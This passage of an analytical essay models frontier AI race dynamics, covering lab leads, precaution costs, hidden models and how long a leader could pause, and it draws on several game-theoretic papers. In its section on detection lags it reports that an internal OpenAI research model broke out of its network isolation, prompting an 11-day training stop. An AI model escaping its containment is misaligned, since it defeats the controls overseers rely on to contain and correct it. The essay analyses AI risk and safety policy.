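| 1.6 | 60 | 1% | 0.03 | 1 | 1% |

The threshold is always a little below L/M, the lead divided by the time precautions take, so the length of the precautions matters as much as the lead. A seven-month lead with two years of precautions gives nearly the same result as a seven-week lead with six months of them. The discount rate has little effect unless precautions take very long.

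Nobody has measured q for an AI developer. A prize can have a permanent part even if the winner never locks anyone out, because a follower that always stays three months behind may lose some customers every month. OpenAI's long spells in first place suggest that a lasting gap is possible, while the growth of Google's Gemini app suggests that the follower need not lose much. For rival governments, q could be far higher. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead implies a q close to 1.

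### What precautions cost in months

The 6 months for M is an assumption, and the evidence on it is mixed. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that Anthropic uses 6 to 12 percent of its compute for safety monitoring, depending on the task. Under the equations in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a lab that moved this much compute into capability research, on top of the usual 50 percent, would finish an 18-month takeoff period only 0.6 to 1.2 months sooner. If precautions caused no other delay, a leader seven weeks ahead could be fully careful even with a permanent prize.

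But full safety in the 2013 model means no chance of disaster, and monitoring on this scale does not achieve that. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If it took five years, the last row of the table would apply, and a leader seven weeks ahead would stop being fully careful once slightly more than 1 percent of the prize was permanent.

The low safety figures in the table are probably too pessimistic. In the 2013 model, each month of precautions removes the same amount of risk, so a developer that spends 1.6 months out of 60 on them is 3 percent safe. In practice, a developer would start with the precautions that remove the most risk for the least delay.

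### Observed head starts in Gan's contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by about 1.08 at the fitted contest sensitivity. The table applies this to three leads within the measured range. The last two columns give the capability gap that each lead represents at the start and end of a full-speed takeoff, as a fraction of all the progress made during the takeoff.

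| Lead | Odds against one rival, multiplied by | Chance of winning against two level rivals | Capability gap at the start | Capability gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 1.13 | 36% | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Four months | 1.35 | 40% | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Seven months | 1.69 | 46% | 0.12 | 0.75 |

With no head start, a lab would have a 33 percent chance of winning against two equally advanced rivals. A seven-week lead is worth little. If the prize is worth 3 and the lab's business is worth 1, the lead raises the lab's expected payoff from 2 to 2.08.

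Yet labs in this contest race hard enough to create a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. They start level and race because of what they would gain from being another month faster. For a seven-week head start to beat a single rival nine times out of ten, contest sensitivity would have to be about 18 times the fitted value, but the labs reach the limit of 95 percent of compute when sensitivity only doubles. Small leads that often change hands are therefore not evidence that developers aren't racing.

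A temporary prize does slow these labs. Suppose the winner has the prize to itself for four months and then the three labs share it equally. At Gan's discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, the part of the prize worth racing for shrinks by 99 percent. The racing hurdle falls from 8.3 to about 0.8 percent a month. That is close to the 0.75 percent hurdle for a prize awarded by lottery, where the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent.

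In Gan's model, if a quarter of the prize is permanent and the rest lasts four months, the hurdle is 2.7 percent and the chance of catastrophe is about one in three. In the one-shot race, a leader seven weeks ahead could still take full precautions with the same permanent share. Its rival must risk a disaster of its own to win, and the leader can give up some of its lead, whereas Gan's labs start level. The one-quarter threshold is therefore specific to Gan's model.

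### Releases as rounds

In Han and colleagues' model of a many-round race, the result depends on whether developers rely on current revenue or on the prospect of a final prize. If each record-setting release counts as one seven-week round, an 18-month takeoff period has about 11 rounds.

With revenue of 4 per round, a precaution cost of 1 and no chance of discovery, the dilemma zone disappears only if the final prize is worth less than about four months of the two developers' combined revenue. If the prize is worth a year of that revenue, the zone covers disaster risks from 0.42 to 0.59, and if it is worth ten years, the zone covers risks from 0.35 to 0.75. For any prize large enough to be called "supremacy", a race of 11 releases is short, and waiting one release before retaliating is usually too long.

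The same release record also fits a race with no final prize, in which each release wins only a few weeks at the top. Developers would then depend on ordinary revenue, as in the long race, and conditional safety would spread once the risk of disaster was above 0.25. Frequent releases would help it spread, because each one gives a developer a chance to respond to a rival that has cut corners. Seventeen changes at the top in little more than two years are compatible with either race, since both look the same until someone reaches the final prize or it becomes clear that none exists.

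### Hidden models as a detection lag

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the detection lag is the time between developing a system internally and deploying it. For OpenAI's o3, this was at least 117 days, although rivals learned about o3 before its deployment, when it was announced.

Rivals can also learn of a developer's internal progress by accident. In March 2026 a misconfigured content system at Anthropic exposed draft announcements of a new model whose training, according to the drafts, was complete. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the company then confirmed it was testing the most capable model it had built. The leak gave rivals this news less than two weeks before the official announcement.

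News that a developer has paused can take even longer to reach competitors. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model broke out of its network isolation. OpenAI disclosed this on 18 November, so a competitor relying on that disclosure would have learned of the stop 59 days after it began and 48 days after it ended. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm stops partly in the hope that its rival will see this and stop too, which cannot happen when an 11-day stop stays private for two months.

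Putting lags of two to four months into the pacing model requires choosing a length for its unit of time. If the unit is a year, the earlier example has safety advancing half as fast as a racing firm and a discount rate of 3 per year. With instant detection, pacing can last if the hazard above the safety threshold is at least 0.5 per year, which means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year. With a two-month lag, the hazard must be at least 0.67. With o3's lag of 117 days, it must be at least 0.78, which means a 54 percent chance of disaster within a year. A firm that raced in secret for those 117 days would gain a permanent lead of about two months.

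The discount rate of 300 percent a year makes these percentages unrealistic, but the direction of the effect is more reliable. Faster progress makes a given delay in detection more harmful, even if companies become no more secretive. If progress were twice as fast, so that a unit lasted six months, a cheating firm would get twice as far in the same 117 days before anyone responded, and pacing would need a hazard of about 0.91 per unit instead of 0.78.

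### How long a leader could stop

A leader could use its lead to stop completely and work on safety, instead of just slowing down. Suppose a US developer is two to four months ahead of a domestic rival that has as much compute and learns nothing from it. Under Gan's equations for a leader and a follower, the developer could stop for only 1.8 to 3.2 months at the start of the takeoff period. If it moved all its research compute into safety for that time, the hazard at any given capability would fall to between 72 and 55 percent of what it was. Stopping for the 60 to 90 days in Amodei's proposal would use up most or all of such a lead.

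The US lead over China would allow a longer stop. The measured lag of six to eight months is in the upper half of the four-to-eight-month range that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan's 12-month catch-up time is harder to support. It implies that the follower does its own research as slowly as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, whereas *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) puts China's computing infrastructure for AI at roughly a tenth of the US total.

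With a tenth of the leader's compute and a lag of seven months, the follower would owe about 53 percent of its progress to diffusion, not 81 percent. It would catch a leader that had stopped in just under ten months. Ten months of safety research with all the research compute would reduce the hazard to about 16 percent of its earlier level. (The tenfold ratio compares whole countries, and the ratio between the two leading developers may be different.)

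By this calculation, the US developers could stop together for about three to five times as long as one company could stop alone. A domestic rule that binds all of them would therefore gain much more time than one company's restraint, even before counting the risk from that company's rivals.

### Whether present leads predict later ones

All these lags come from a period when people did most of the research, and that period may be ending. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's research and development, up from effectively zero in February 2026, according to Scripps News. Anthropic defines leading a task as taking it from a general instruction to a finished result, with a person mainly reviewing the outcome.

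The case against relying on past leads is that a lead of the same length will soon give a developer a larger advantage. By the end of the takeoff Gan models, a developer seven weeks ahead would do research more than twice as fast as a rival with equal compute.

Acceleration could make a temporary prize permanent if it opens a large enough capability gap. A leader that can use its AI to outpace every rival, or to deny them chips or customers, has a q close to 1, and the seven-week leader's safety then falls back to 0.27. Without such a gap, acceleration does not change the one-shot calculation, because the lead and the time precautions take are both measured in months, so L/M stays the same.

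The contest also changes if the prize goes to the more capable lab and not just to the earlier one. Suppose a lab's odds of winning depend on its capability gap, and a seven-week lead at the start of the takeoff period still multiplies those odds by 1.13. The same lead at the end of the period would multiply them by about 7. Each month of lead would then matter most when the systems were most dangerous. Models with a constant contest sensitivity leave out this effect.

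Secrecy could also lengthen the leads, because a rival cannot train on the outputs of a model it cannot use. According to unwire.hk, Anthropic and OpenAI are discussing whether to keep their most capable models for internal use or open them only for certain purposes. Anthropic has already withheld one model. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) lists a score of 77.8 for that model on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, against 57.7 for the best of the three released models in the comparison.

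In Gan's equations, if diffusion continues at the same rate and both sides race, the follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still be about six months behind when the leader finishes the takeoff period, having covered 29 percent of it. If diffusion ends at the start of that period, the follower would be about 14 months behind, having covered only 6 percent.

A rival with equal hardware is much harder to outpace. If it starts three months behind, with no diffusion, it is only about one month behind when the leader finishes. The leader needed three months to do the work that separates them, using the chips and models of the time, but the rival needs only one month with later ones. The capability gap still grows, to 0.25 of the takeoff period's progress, but that is half of what a constant three-month lag would give. Among US companies with similar access to chips, automation could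 therefore shorten leads in months while widening them in capability.

The record since 2023 gives some support to the view that rivals will stay close. The capabilities index began to rise faster in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also cites a 40 percent acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, a measure of how long a task AI can complete. Leads became shorter in the same period. When GPT-4 was in front, its closest rival was almost a year behind, a lead equal to about 8 points on the index at the pace of the time. A three-month lead at the faster pace is equal to about 4 points. But several of today's competitors were still building their first large models in 2023, so their arrival may explain the shorter leads.

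*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues against assuming that a national lead will last. On Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two anonymous models' answers, the best US model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3. The paper attributes the narrowing to the spread of knowledge and to efficiency gains that let competitors reach the frontier with far fewer resources.

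These figures overstate the convergence. As the best models approach a perfect score on a test, the gap in points shrinks even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. Measured in months, the Chinese lag has stayed at around half a year or more. The lag has not grown even though the United States has much more compute, which is still evidence against a runaway leader.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) examines why developers converge by comparing each developer's new model with the one it replaces, capability by capability. It finds that developers improve most where they lag. After accounting for how good the old model was, it finds no evidence that a stronger rival predicts a stronger new model. Gaps close mainly where a developer was weak, which fits diminishing returns, where each further improvement is harder than the last. The data are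 observational, so the study cannot identify the cause.

If diminishing returns keep rivals close together, secrecy will not separate them, because followers can catch up without copying the leader. But automated research could separate them if better models made further improvement easier rather than harder. This happens in Gan's equations, where research productivity rises tenfold. If imitation keeps rivals together, secrecy is more likely than automated research to separate them, and withheld models are a reason to expect longer leads.

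No developer has visibly pulled away in the first months of automation. In Epoch AI's July scores, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro were 0.3 points apart, five months after Claude began to lead research tasks at Anthropic. But those scores cover only released models, so they would not show whether a developer was pulling away with an unreleased one.
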